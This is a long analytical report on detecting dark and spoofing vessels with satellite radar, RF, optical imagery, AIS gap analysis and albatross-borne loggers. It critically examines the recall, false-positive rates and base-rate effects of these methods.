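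| Threshold (ships per km²) | Unmatched ships | Share of all detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 99 | 20.1% |
| 0.000025 (best estimate) | 102 | 20.7% |
| 0.0001 | 109 | 22.1% |

Changing the threshold twentyfold added only ten dark ships to the count, because few pairs scored near it. These were open waters, though, and the count would probably depend more on the threshold in a crowded strait, where one ship may match several broadcasts.

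Choosing a threshold is also somewhat circular. Kroodsma and colleagues reason that a monitor should accept a match if the broadcasting ship is more likely to be at that spot than a dark ship or a false detection. That requires knowing how common dark ships are, which is what the monitor is trying to find out. They relied on two analysts to review the pairs by hand, then confirmed that the resulting density of dark ships was roughly consistent with the threshold.

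### Radio emissions, photographs and night lights

Crews that switch off AIS still use radios and navigation radar, and satellites can pick up these emissions and calculate where they came from. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial system that locates a transmitter to within about a kilometre in good conditions and passes over again roughly every three hours. The signal does not identify the ship, though analysts may recognise the same transmitter later. A ship with several devices can also produce several detections.

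The companies that collect these data do not publish them, so Grimm and colleagues simulated them. They took the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States, shifted individual positions by about a kilometre on average, and tested whether a program could tell which track each position came from. Where two or more tracks were plausible, their statistical model chose correctly 86 percent of the time, while a simple rule that picked the track nearest in space and time was correct 90 percent of the time.

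They also removed the tracks of a fifth of the vessels to imitate dark ships. For 70 percent of the radio detections from these vessels, no broadcasting ship was near enough to cause confusion, but the other 30 percent were harder. Given one detection from a broadcasting ship and one from a dark ship, the simple rule gave the broadcasting ship the better match about 90 percent of the time.

The test covered ships with no track at all. To keep the correct answers unambiguous, the researchers discarded tracks with implausible speeds and split the remaining tracks wherever a ship was silent for more than about nine minutes. The data therefore largely excluded ships that go dark mid-voyage or broadcast a false route, which are among those a coast guard would most want to find.

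Optical satellites take pictures in which a person can make out deck colours, pipework and ships lying side by side, but they need daylight and clear skies. Other sensors detect lights at night. The most detailed of these in the survey *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images* has pixels 375 to 750 metres across, far larger than any fishing boat. It can still detect boats that fish with bright lamps, because the lamps stand out against a dark sea.

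Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined these sensors in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, a study of the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. Few of the boats there broadcast on AIS, but the tracks of those that did helped connect the fleet to China. Radar found large metal hulls through cloud. In optical images, a neural network recognised pair trawlers, which sail side by side with one net between them. The night sensor picked up boats that use powerful lamps to attract squid.

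The study found that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished illegally in North Korean waters in 2017, and more than 700 in 2018. It estimated their catch at over 164,000 metric tons of squid, worth more than $440 million. Meanwhile, about 3,000 small North Korean boats were fishing in Russian waters, mostly illegally. No single sensor could have supported these estimates. Radar could not show which vessels were towing a net together, and the night sensor could not detect trawlers that had no bright lamps.

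However, the researchers had chosen where to look. The later global map by Paolo and colleagues showed that most of the undisclosed fishing around North Korea was on the other, western side of the peninsula. From 2017 to 2019, those waters had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres.

### Catching a false position

AIS messages can sometimes expose a false report without another sensor. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, checked the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels over about two months. Their program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It marks a report as suspicious if the ship appears more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, moves faster than 60 knots or is on land. The program records an episode only if at least 70 percent of the positions in a 30-minute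 window are suspicious, so isolated errors do not count. It recorded 17,936 episodes involving 2,663 vessels.

An identity that appears in two places at nearly the same time fails the same speed test. The Pirop's two positions were 800 kilometres apart. If a tracking system treats them as one track and the reports arrive a minute apart, the tanker seems to travel at about 26,000 knots.

Such a jump can also occur without any deception. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) warns that duplicated identity numbers and delayed messages can distort a track in ways that look like spoofing. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) found ships sharing placeholder numbers under generic names such as "NATO SHIP". They also filtered out jumps that ran exactly north-south or east-west, because a transmission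 error in one coordinate can cause them.

A ship may also report a false position because someone has deceived its crew. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, the ship's receiver calculates a wrong position from them, and the transponder broadcasts that position. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its GPS was spoofed.

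Interference of this kind usually affects many ships at once, and both research groups use that to recognise it. Raymaker and colleagues looked for places where the false tracks of several ships coincided. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of GPS spoofing. Winkel and colleagues identify interference only when the reported positions of at least two ships jump from the same area, typically 10 kilometres in radius, to almost exactly the same spot.

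Both methods exclude a ship that is alone in reporting a false position, because its transponder may be faulty. That is reasonable for mapping interference, but it also excludes a single tanker whose crew is falsifying its position. The shape of a false track is also not enough to tell whether the crew or outside interference is responsible. Some of the tankers falsifying their signals off Malaysia appeared to sail in perfect circles, but Raymaker and colleagues found near-perfect circles where outside interference was the likely cause.

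A careful crew can evade the speed test by faking a slow voyage in open water or, as the crew of the Oxis did, a stay at anchor.

The best check on a track like that is to look for a ship at the broadcast position. A single empty image proves little, especially for a small boat. In the images that Kroodsma and colleagues used, radar missed 4 of the 46 ships longer than 62 metres. But the Tivy Gold was missing from eleven images. If radar missed large ships at that rate, independently each time, the chance of eleven misses would be about two in a trillion.

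The signal may also come from fishing gear rather than a ship. Longline crews attach AIS beacons to their gear, probably to help them retrieve it, and Kroodsma and colleagues had to remove 911 of these beacons from their data, in waters with only 203 broadcasting ships.

### What the newest detectors leave out

A silent ship may not have been required to broadcast, because the AIS rules depend on gross tonnage. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026), in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, describe a program that estimates a ship's length, width and type from radar, then uses these to estimate its gross tonnage.

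Errors in estimating a ship's dimensions add to the error in its estimated tonnage. On a test set of images with 10-metre pixels, the average tonnage error was 14 percent when the program had the ship's true dimensions and 58 percent when it had to estimate them. If the estimate for a ship of 400 gross tonnage were 58 percent too low, it would be 168, under the limit of 300 for international voyages. The method also assumes that dark vessels are silent, and does not test for false broadcasts.

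Arun Sharma's *Dark VesselNet* (2026) describes a more ambitious design that combines radar, optical images and AIS tracks. It treats detection as "a disagreement problem", in which a ship deserves attention when the sources conflict and neither poor coverage nor timing can explain the conflict. The design includes a search for gaps in AIS tracks and a plan for matching broadcasts to radar detections. The paper's introduction lists spoofing as something a detector must handle, but the software has no test for it. The published evidence consists of 15 checks that parts of the code behave as intended. One, for example, checks that the program reports a gap when a ship could not have covered the distance in time. Sharma has not measured how many dark vessels the system finds.

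Most of these methods would also miss a ship that uses another ship's identity, unless an analyst noticed that its hull did not match that ship's.

### Where the sensors cannot see

Sentinel-1 misses most boats shorter than 15 metres, though a small metal boat may reflect enough to show up when a wooden or fibreglass one of the same size does not. A ship lying broadside to the radar is easier to detect than one pointing towards it. Rough water hides small boats by brightening the background, as in the worked example.

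Paolo and colleagues also left out waters within a kilometre of shore, where rocks and inaccurately mapped coastlines cause false detections, and much of the polar seas, where ice causes them. Their images cover just over 15 percent of the ocean. Those waters contain over three quarters of industrial activity at sea, but a crew can avoid Sentinel-1 by going further out to sea.

Even in the waters it covers, a satellite passes over each spot only occasionally. Together, the two Sentinel-1 satellites imaged most coastal waters about every six days, until one failed in December 2021 and left the other with a twelve-day cycle. If two tankers met for 24 hours at a random time to transfer cargo, the chance of catching them in an image would be about one in six with both satellites and one in twelve with one. A shorter transfer would be even less likely to appear in an image.

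Transfers at sea are hard to detect by radar even when the timing is right. Detection rates fall when ships are less than a kilometre apart, because one ship can fall within the ring of sea that the program uses as background for the other. In the worked example, suppose a bright neighbouring ship raised the background mean from 100 to 110 and the standard deviation from 10 to 30. The threshold would rise from 320 to 770, and the program would no longer flag the pixel with a value of 350.

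Two tankers moored side by side may also merge into a single bright object. If one is broadcasting normally, the program could match the object to that ship's signal and count it as publicly tracked. The silent tanker would then be missing from the data.

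## What share of hidden ships is found, and how can anyone know?

Nobody has measured what share of hidden ships satellites find, because that would take a complete list of hidden ships. Researchers know how many ships on radar images match no AIS broadcast, and how often radar finds ships that are broadcasting. They combine the two figures to estimate the size of a hidden fleet. This assumes that silent ships show up on radar about as well as broadcasting ships of the same length.

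### What the global map counted

Paolo and colleagues detected vessels 23.1 million times in the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They estimate that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, along with 21 to 30 percent of other vessel activity, mostly transport and energy.

The published percentages are shares of the average number of vessels present at any moment, not of 23.1 million ships. A trawler that works the same ground all year may appear in dozens of images, and the satellites photographed some waters more often than others, so the researchers divided the number of detections at each spot by the number of satellite passes. The results add up to an average of about 63,300 vessels, of which about 30,000 matched no broadcast. A boat at sea all year therefore counts twelve times as much as one that fishes for a month.

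The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the program that separates fishing vessels from others. Its results depend on how common the researchers assume fishing vessels to be. If they assume two thirds of vessels fish, the program classifies 77 percent of the 30,000 untracked vessels, about 23,100, as fishing vessels. If they assume one third, it classifies 63 percent, about 18,900. The estimated total number of fishing vessels changes too, so the untracked share of fishing vessels only moves between 72 and 76 percent. Allowing for wrong matches and for ships that radar missed would widen the range.

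The study did not show that most of these vessels were hiding or breaking a law. Not every boat has to broadcast its position, as the European Space Agency's *Global vessel detections* (2024) points out. Paolo and colleagues detected more than 5 untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, but even these locations are weak evidence of lawbreaking, because many protected areas allow some fishing.

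Most known offenders, on the other hand, do not broadcast AIS. Kroodsma and colleagues note that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on a list of illegal fishing vessels broadcast it in 2020 and 2021. Of about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour, around a quarter did. But a few hundred listed ships can account for very little of the 30,000 untracked vessels at sea at any moment.

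The three-quarters figure also does not apply to the high seas, most of which Sentinel-1 does not image. Far from shore, 60 to 90 percent of fishing vessels use AIS, compared with about 25 percent of those on the map.

### Recall by ship length

To measure recall, Paolo and colleagues picked out ships that had sent an AIS position within two minutes of a radar image. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 740 metres in that time, so they knew fairly precisely where each one should appear. They then checked whether the radar had detected a ship there.

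| Ship length | Share of broadcasting ships that radar found |
|---|---|
| Over 50 metres | More than 95% |
| 25 to 50 metres | About 80% |
| 15 to 20 metres | About 60%, the rate the researchers tuned the detector to reach |
| Under 15 metres | Radar misses most |

Tankers and cargo ships are nearly all in the top row. Many industrial fishing vessels are 10 to 20 metres long, a range where recall falls steeply. Paolo and colleagues conclude that there are probably substantially more such vessels than they detected, but they did not correct the global map for this. If radar misses a 12-metre boat that isn't broadcasting AIS, the boat is left out of both the count of untracked vessels and the total. Because small boats seldom carry AIS, the true untracked share is probably above three quarters.

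Optical satellite images have since revealed many boats that the radar map missed. In July 2025, according to its *Open ocean project timeline*, Global Fishing Watch released detections from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images have 10-metre pixels. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports about three times as many vessels as on the 2024 map, partly because optical images show wooden and fibreglass hulls that reflect radar poorly.

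That does not mean radar found only a third of the ships it was looking for, because the new images cover 30 percent more ocean and show some boats under 10 metres, which the radar study did not set out to count. Sharper images show even more boats. Global Fishing Watch's *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus* describes an image with 3-metre pixels, taken during a two-day lobster season in the Florida Keys. It shows more than 40 boats too small for Sentinel-2 to detect, and Sentinel-2 would have undercounted the vessels there about tenfold. More than two million fishing vessels are under 12 metres long, so a recall figure means little without a minimum vessel length.

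Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency*, which presents its 2025 annual report, goes further, claiming that the organisation has mapped 100 percent of the global industrial fishing fleet. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this percentage without a complete list of the fleet, and none exists. The claim may only mean that the maps now cover all the waters where the fleet is known to work.

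The number of dark ships in the new data also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Wei (2025), in the user guide *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, recommends a score above 0.001 for reliable matches between ships and AIS broadcasts, and a score below 0.00001 for finding ships that are definitely not on AIS. Ships with scores in between are "potential" matches, which an analyst can count as dark or not.

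### Why broadcasting ships are the yardstick

As is usual in this field, the recall figures above describe ships that were broadcasting their positions. *Ship Detection With SAR C-Band Satellite Images* (Alexandre, Devillers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 138 papers on finding ships with the kind of radar Sentinel-1 carries. Researchers generally checked their results against AIS, which they treated as "ground truth", or against labels experts had drawn on the images.

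Detection rates vary even for broadcasting ships. Only two of the reviewed papers that used traditional methods, such as brightness thresholds, discussed ship size in their results. One detected about 80 percent of ships under 20 metres, while the other detected 40 percent of ships under 60 metres. Sea conditions, radar settings and detection method can all affect recall, so one study's figure may not apply to another.

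Papers on neural networks are often less informative, because most of them measure ships in pixels. Under one common standard, an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels, a square of 32 by 32. That square is 96 metres across with 3-metre pixels and 320 metres across, about the length of a supertanker, with 10-metre pixels. A fisheries officer can learn little about trawlers from a detection rate for "small" ships defined this way.

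Expert labels don't depend on AIS, but experts can be unsure about a ship or miss it entirely. *xView3-SAR*, a large dataset for training and testing programs that look for dark fishing vessels, combines AIS matches with the judgement of people who studied the radar images. In the final test set, people alone supplied about 45 percent of the labels. About 24 percent of all vessels in the dataset have low-confidence labels, which annotators were told to use when "mostly guessing". The analysis of the winning program's performance by ship size leaves those vessels out. A ship that isn't broadcasting AIS and is too faint for an annotator to notice has no label at all, so missing it doesn't lower a program's score.

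Newer work has not solved this problem. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested software that recognises the same ship in two satellite images. Off Dakar it re-identified 8 of the 10 ships that AIS could confirm, a detection rate of 80 percent. It also picked out one dark vessel in both images, but no detection rate can be calculated for dark vessels because AIS cannot show how many the software failed to recognise.

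All this would matter less if silent ships looked like broadcasting ones. Large steel ships probably do, since a tanker's hull reflects radar equally well with its transponder on or off. This is more doubtful for smaller boats. Alexandre and colleagues point out that a large non-metal ship can return a very weak echo, while a small boat with a radar reflector stands out. In *xView3-SAR*, small vessels were harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere, perhaps because more of them there have non-metal hulls. If recall for boats of the same length differs between two seas, it may also differ between boats with AIS and boats without.

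### From 88 detections to 172 ships

Kroodsma and colleagues did correct for silent ships that radar missed. Their 24 images came from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2, with pixels about 40 metres wide. According to AIS, the images contained 529 broadcasting ships, with each ship counted once per image. Radar detected 493 ships, of which 391 matched broadcasts and 102 did not. It therefore missed 138 of the broadcasting ships, or about a quarter, nearly all of them under 60 metres long. The share of ships detected rose roughly linearly with length, from about 20 percent at 20 metres to over 90 percent at 60 metres.

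A broadcasting ship that radar misses is still on AIS. A silent ship that radar misses is on neither, and researchers can only infer that it exists. The basic step is to divide the number of detections at each length by the recall for that length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar detects 10 silent ships of 20 metres and 9 of 60 metres:

10 / 0.2 + 9 / 0.9 = 50 + 10 = 60

The 19 detections imply 60 ships. Of the 41 that radar missed, 40 are small.

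The real calculation is harder because radar measures length poorly at this resolution. A ship that appears to be 50 metres long may be 30, and recall is very different at those two lengths. Kroodsma and colleagues used the matched ships, whose lengths they knew from AIS, to work out how much radar lengths tend to differ from true lengths. They then looked for the set of true lengths that best explained the unmatched detections, after allowing for missed ships and errors in length.

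| | Indian Ocean | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 9 |
| Unmatched detections | 88 | 14 |
| Estimated silent ships | 172 ± 30 | 19 ± 3 |
| Average recall this implies | 51% | 74% |
| Estimated share of fishing vessels not broadcasting | 32–40% | 10–12% |

The correction nearly doubles the Indian Ocean count but adds only about a third to the Pacific count, because the silent ships in the Indian Ocean were smaller. Kroodsma and colleagues estimate that their median length was 30 to 35 metres, compared with 40 to 45 metres in the Pacific.

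The margin of 30 is a 90 percent confidence interval. To calculate it, the researchers ran 10,000 trials on broadcasting ships. In each trial they estimated recall from some of the ships, then used that estimate and the radar detections of the remaining ships to predict how many remained. The predictions were off by about 9 percent on average, which is good evidence that the method works for broadcasting ships.

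The margin is too narrow for silent ships, by an unknown amount. Kroodsma and colleagues warn that ships without AIS may have different radar properties, for instance because of hull material, and that the margin does not account for this. If radar found only 30 percent of the silent ships in the Indian Ocean images, rather than 51 percent, the 88 detections would represent about 290 ships.

The official register of tuna vessels offers a partial check. Boats from Taiwan and the Seychelles did about 90 percent of the AIS-tracked fishing in the Indian Ocean study area. Among the fishing vessels registered there, 38 percent of Taiwan's and 39 percent of the Seychelles' did not appear on AIS. Both figures are close to the radar-based estimate of 32 to 40 percent, although a registered boat may have been fishing somewhere else at the time.

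Kroodsma and colleagues think it plausible that all the silent ships they detected belonged to these two fleets. Taiwan did not require AIS on its fishing vessels at the time, and the researchers knew of no such rule in the Seychelles, so the silent ships may have been mostly registered boats with no duty to broadcast. Researchers cannot use the register to count unlicensed boats that radar also missed, which are the ones an enforcement agency would most like to count.

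### Two sensors and the ships that neither finds

Ecologists developed a method for estimating how many members of a population appear on neither of two incomplete lists. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later count how many in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that the method also works for lists of patients, because a name on a list serves as a tag. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies it to official and church records to estimate how many deaths neither recorded.

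For ships, let n1 be the number that the first sensor finds, n2 the number that the second finds, m the number that both find, and N the true total. If the sensors are independent, the first finds the same share of the second sensor's ships as it does of all ships:

m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar satellite finds 120 ships, a satellite that listens for radio emissions finds 100, and 60 ships are on both lists. Radar found 60 of the 100 ships on the radio list, so its estimated recall is 60 percent. The estimated total is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200 ships. The two satellites found 160 different ships between them, so they missed an estimated 40.

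Now add 100 evasive ships to the same waters. They have wooden hulls and keep radio silence, so each satellite finds only 10 of them, and just one of these is on both lists.

| | Present | Found by radar | Found by radio | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ships | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Evasive ships | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 130 | 110 | 61 |

The analyst knows only the last three numbers in the bottom row. The formula gives 130 × 110 / 61, or about 234 ships, but there are actually 300. It also gives radar a recall of 61 out of 110, or 55 percent, but the true figure is 43 percent overall and 10 percent for the evasive ships.

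The estimate is too low because the ships that evade one sensor also tend to evade the other. Nearly all the ships that the radio satellite finds are ordinary ones, which radar also finds easily, so comparing the two lists overstates the share of all ships that radar finds. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes the same bias in counts of people, as well as the opposite one, where the estimate is too high because being on one list makes a person less likely to be on the other. That could happen at sea if one sensor mainly found steel ships and another mainly found small wooden boats with bright fishing lamps.

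The first kind of bias is visible in Kroodsma and colleagues' data. Treating AIS and radar as the two sensors gives 529 × 493 / 391, or about 667 ships, of which 138 would be silent. Their own estimate for both oceans combined is 191 silent ships. The simple formula gives a lower number because silent ships were harder for radar to detect than broadcasting ones, mainly due to their smaller size. Kroodsma and colleagues accounted for this with a separate recall for each ship length. The same approach would work for hull material or the crew's efforts to hide only if researchers knew these things about each ship.

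Two lists alone are not enough to measure the bias. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that researchers cannot test the independence assumption directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are related requires a third. A third sensor would also help at sea if it could find some of the ships that the first two miss, but the estimate would still omit any ship that all three miss.

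### What the albatrosses found

Crews cannot plan around a sensor they do not know about. Starting in November 2018, Weimerskirch, Collet and colleagues tested such a sensor in the southern Indian Ocean by attaching small loggers to 169 albatrosses (*Ocean sentinel albatrosses locate illegal vessels*, 2020). Each logger recorded the bird's position and detected ships' navigation radar, which crews usually leave on for safety. Albatrosses can see a boat from up to 30 kilometres away and often fly to it. Once a bird was within about 5 kilometres, the logger could detect the radar and report the position by satellite.

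Crews had little chance of noticing the loggers on the birds. Co-author Alexandre Corbeau explained in Mongabay's *Any illegal fishing going on around here?* (2020) that the researchers used plumage-coloured tape and that a logger could report a boat before its crew could see the bird. He also said that hundreds of birds follow the boats at any time.

In six months the birds ranged over more than 47 million square kilometres and detected 353 vessels. Press accounts give different figures for how many of these had no AIS. CNRS's *How widespread is illegal fishing?* (2020), a press release from the French research agency, gives "more than a third", while Argos' *Albatrosses Detect Illegal Fishing Boats* gives both 28 percent and nearly 37 percent. The paper shows that the figures cover different waters:

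| Waters | Share of detections without AIS |
|---|---|
| All 353 detections | 28.2% |
| National zones | 25.8% |
| International waters | 36.9% |

"More than a third" therefore applies only to international waters. The three percentages are consistent only if about 76 of the 353 detections were in international waters and about 28 of those 76 were without AIS. With so few cases, chance could easily move the figure by ten percentage points in either direction.

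It is also not quite clear whether the 353 are boats or encounters with boats. Weimerskirch and colleagues call them different boats, but also "boat events", and mention that the birds detected each declared vessel around the Crozet and Kerguelen islands several times. The percentages are probably best read as shares of encounters.

Some of the coverage and the published paper's title go too far in calling these vessels illegal. Corbeau told Mongabay that the many boats without AIS in national zones meant many illegal boats, though according to the article this still needed confirmation. According to the paper, most of the vessels without AIS around Crozet and Kerguelen were French navy ships on patrol or declared fishing boats that had briefly switched it off, and the authorities could still follow the fishing boats on VMS. The birds found no undeclared fishing vessels in those two zones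 but found two around Amsterdam Island. None of the vessels they detected around South Africa's Prince Edward Islands had AIS.

The loggers registered radar on only 188 of the 403 occasions (47 percent) when AIS showed a ship within 5 kilometres of a bird. The logger model that sampled every five minutes registered radar on 55 percent of these occasions, compared with 35 percent for the model that sampled every fifteen. Wandering albatrosses also approached fishing vessels more often than other ships. After coming within 30 kilometres, they approached fishing vessels 40 percent of the time and other ships 11 percent of the time.

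Missing half the ships does not distort the share without AIS, as long as the loggers miss silent and broadcasting ships equally often. The share would be too low if some crews switched off their radar along with their AIS, because those ships would not be counted. The study cannot rule this out, but switching off radar is dangerous in the Southern Ocean, where a crew without it may not see an iceberg in time. Because of that danger, the method still has some value even though crews can now read about it.

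### Detection rates and ships that adapt

The recall figures of Paolo and colleagues apply only to ships that appear in a radar image. Even with both Sentinel-1 satellites working, two tankers that meet for 24 hours at a random time have about a one in six chance of appearing in an image. With a recall of 95 percent, the overall chance of detection is therefore about 16 percent.

If the crews time a transfer to avoid the satellite, the chance could fall close to zero while recall within the images stayed at 95 percent. They don't need secret information to do this. Sentinel-2, for instance, always passes over at around 10:30 a.m. local time, as Wei notes, so it will never photograph a transfer that starts at dusk and ends before dawn.

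How far a published rate applies to an evasive ship thus depends on what the crew can change. They can't make a 250-metre steel hull shorter or much less reflective, so the rate for large ships should hold for a silent tanker alone in open water, if an image covers it. But they can choose where and when to meet another ship and how close to lie to it, and all three choices affect the chance of detection.

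This kind of recall also does not measure how often a monitor detects a false identity. A tanker that uses another ship's identity but reports its own true position counts as a success in the recall figures if the two ships are roughly the same length.

A better test would use ships whose crews are trying to hide but whose real positions are known. Researchers could partly do this by searching radar images for boats that report on VMS but not on AIS, which would measure recall for ships that at least don't broadcast publicly. But a captain who reports to the government every few hours has little reason to avoid its satellites, so recall for the most evasive ships would remain unknown. A fall in unmatched detections from one year to the next could therefore mean that fewer crews are hiding or that they have become better at staying out of the images.

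## How often does a silent ship have an innocent reason?

A monitor that looks for hidden ships can also cast suspicion on a crew that has done nothing illegal. Some gaps in AIS tracks come from poor reception, and some crews switch off their transponders for lawful reasons. Researchers have estimated how often gaps are deliberate, at least for fishing vessels far from shore, but nobody has measured how often crews switch off to conceal an offence.

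### Finding the deliberate gaps

The estimate comes from *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022), the study behind Global Fishing Watch's findings on why fishing crews go dark. The researchers used AIS messages that two satellite companies collected from 2017 to 2019, including more than 3.7 billion from fishing vessels. Gaps of several hours are common in these data, so they first discarded those that poor reception could easily explain.

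They left out waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals often interfere and a ship leaving the range of a shore antenna may enter an area with poor satellite coverage. They also dropped gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies widely from hour to hour, and excluded areas where satellites were likely to receive 10 or fewer positions per vessel per day.

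The remaining gaps had to pass one more test, based on how well satellites had been receiving that ship's signal. The version now in use, described in Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats*, requires at least 14 satellite positions in the 12 hours before the gap. Suppose satellites pick up a longliner 22 times between midnight and noon, then not at all for 30 hours. The program flags that gap as probably deliberate. If they had picked it up only nine times that morning, the program would not flag the gap, because reception was already patchy.

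This procedure flagged 55,368 gaps, from vessels using 5,269 radio identity numbers. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in the study area had at least one gap. The gaps made up between 3.2 and 6.0 percent of the fleet's time at sea. The upper figure counts every gap in full, totaling more than 4.9 million hours, while the lower one caps each gap at two weeks. The researchers gave both figures because their two methods of estimating a silent ship's location gave different results for longer gaps.

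### What the detector gets wrong

Welch and colleagues chose their rule by testing several candidates on a labelled set of gaps built with data from a third satellite company, exactEarth. A message that exactEarth received during a gap proves that the transponder was on. The lack of such a message is weaker evidence that it was off, so some of the labels may be wrong.

The chosen rule had a precision of 0.86 and a false-positive rate of 3.72 percent. If the full dataset resembles the test set, about 47,600 of the 55,368 flagged gaps were deliberate and about 7,750 were accidental.

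Recall can be worked out from a third figure, the F0.5 score, which was 0.739. This score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Putting in the published figures gives:

0.739 = 1.25 × 0.86 × R / (0.25 × 0.86 + R)

0.739 × (0.215 + R) = 1.075 × R

0.159 = 0.336 × R

R ≈ 0.47

The rule therefore found about 47 percent of the deliberate gaps in the test. The figure is approximate because the published numbers are rounded and the score comes from repeated splits of the test data. The rule's share of all deliberate silences must be lower, because the filters had already removed any that were short or close to shore, such as a gap of eight hours or one 30 nautical miles from land.

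Welch and colleagues accepted these misses in order to keep only the gaps they were most confident about. The F0.5 score favours that kind of rule. A rule with the two figures reversed, which caught 86 percent of deliberate gaps but was right only 47 percent of the time, would have scored 0.52.

That rule seems sensible for a study of where and why fleets go dark. Missed gaps make a hot spot look weaker than it is, but false ones are probably most common where reception is worst, so they could create a hot spot where nobody is hiding and throw suspicion on every fleet that fishes there. The rule would work badly for a coast guard that needed to be sure of catching a particular ship.

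### The same detector on two fleets

The precision of 0.86 holds only at the test set's base rate. The published figures imply that about a third of the gaps in that set were deliberate. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 10,000 gaps at three base rates.

| Share of gaps that are deliberate | Deliberate gaps flagged | Accidental gaps flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
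| 33%, as in the test set | 1,551 of 3,300 | 249 of 6,700 | 86% |
| 20% | 940 of 2,000 | 298 of 8,000 | 76% |
| 0.5% | 24 of 50 | 370 of 9,950 | 6% |

At 20 percent, about three flags in four are correct, but at 0.5 percent there are about 15 false flags for every correct one. An official who applied the paper's 0.86 to the last fleet would be badly misled.

A base rate that low is plausible for a fleet whose crews almost never switch off their transponders, or in waters where poor reception causes many accidental gaps. Poor reception would probably also raise the false-positive rate, which would reduce precision further.

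These figures also cover only whether a crew switched off its transponder on purpose. Suppose half of the deliberate gaps in the 20 percent fleet had a lawful reason, which is an invented share, and the detector flagged lawful and unlawful gaps at the same rate. Only about 38 percent of its flags would then point to an offence.

### Radar detections that may not be ships

False positives are even harder to measure on radar images, because calculating a detector's false-positive rate requires knowing which patches of sea were empty, and nobody keeps records of that.

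Paolo and colleagues therefore estimated the number of false detections per unit of area. They took 150 million square kilometres of imagery from waters more than 20 kilometres from shore where AIS showed very little traffic. They chose countries with relatively good AIS use and reception, so there should have been few silent ships. They counted every unmatched detection there as false. This gave an upper limit of 5.4 false detections per 10,000 square kilometres, which they equate to about 2 percent of all detections. The true rate is probably lower, because many of the unmatched detections were probably real ships.

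The two figures are hard to reconcile. The study found an average of 63,300 vessels at any moment in a little over 15 percent of the ocean, or roughly 12 per 10,000 square kilometres. An upper limit of 5.4 would be nearly half of that density, while 2 percent of it would be only about 0.2. The units may be wrong. The 2 percent figure is easier to believe, because half of all the vessel activity fell in less than 3 percent of the mapped area, and random false detections would probably be more spread out.

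Even a 2 percent rate of false detections affects the count of dark ships more than the count of all ships. Noise seldom lines up with a ship's broadcast, so nearly all false detections end up in the untracked group. Two percent of 63,300 is about 1,300, or around 4 percent of the 30,000 vessels the study counted as untracked.

### Why crews switched off

Even when a gap is probably deliberate, investigators still have to work out the crew's motive. Welch and colleagues studied motives indirectly by comparing places where crews switched off AIS with places where vessels fished and no crew switched it off. They divided the sea into a grid and trained a model made of many small decision trees to distinguish the two kinds of cell. The model used eight factors, including distance to shore, distance to reported pirate attacks, and the hours that refrigerated cargo ships had spent loitering nearby.

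They trained separate models for the four main types of fishing gear, because the motives seemed likely to differ. Purse seiners encircle schools of tuna with a net, and squid jiggers fish with lures on lines.

| Gear | Vessel time hidden | Most important factor (share of the model's predictive power) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seines | 10.7–20.6% | Distance to pirate attacks (22%) |
| Squid jiggers | 5.0–7.2% | Loitering cargo ships (37%) |
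| Trawlers | 3.5–5.0% | Chlorophyll, a sign of rich fishing grounds (50%) |
| Drifting longlines | 2.0–4.6% | Distance to shore (33%) |

The percentages in the last column show how much each factor helped the model distinguish the two kinds of cell. They do not mean, for example, that 22 percent of purse seiners' gaps were due to pirates.

In the model for all gear types combined, loitering cargo ships were by far the most important factor, at 49 percent. More than half of the squid jiggers' gaps happened close enough to one of these ships for a transfer of catch. The researchers take this as a sign that crews want to keep such transfers out of public view, possibly because some are unauthorised.

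Gaps were most common around 200 nautical miles from shore, where national waters usually end. More than 96 percent of the gaps near such a boundary were next to a foreign country's waters. Some of this clustering would occur without any evasion, because many of the world's best fishing grounds lie just outside these boundaries. Welch and colleagues therefore compared the gaps with fishing activity. The areas next to the waters of Argentina, Russia and Peru had a larger share of the gaps than of the fishing. In and around waters that two countries both claim, gaps were twice as common as expected from the amount of fishing.

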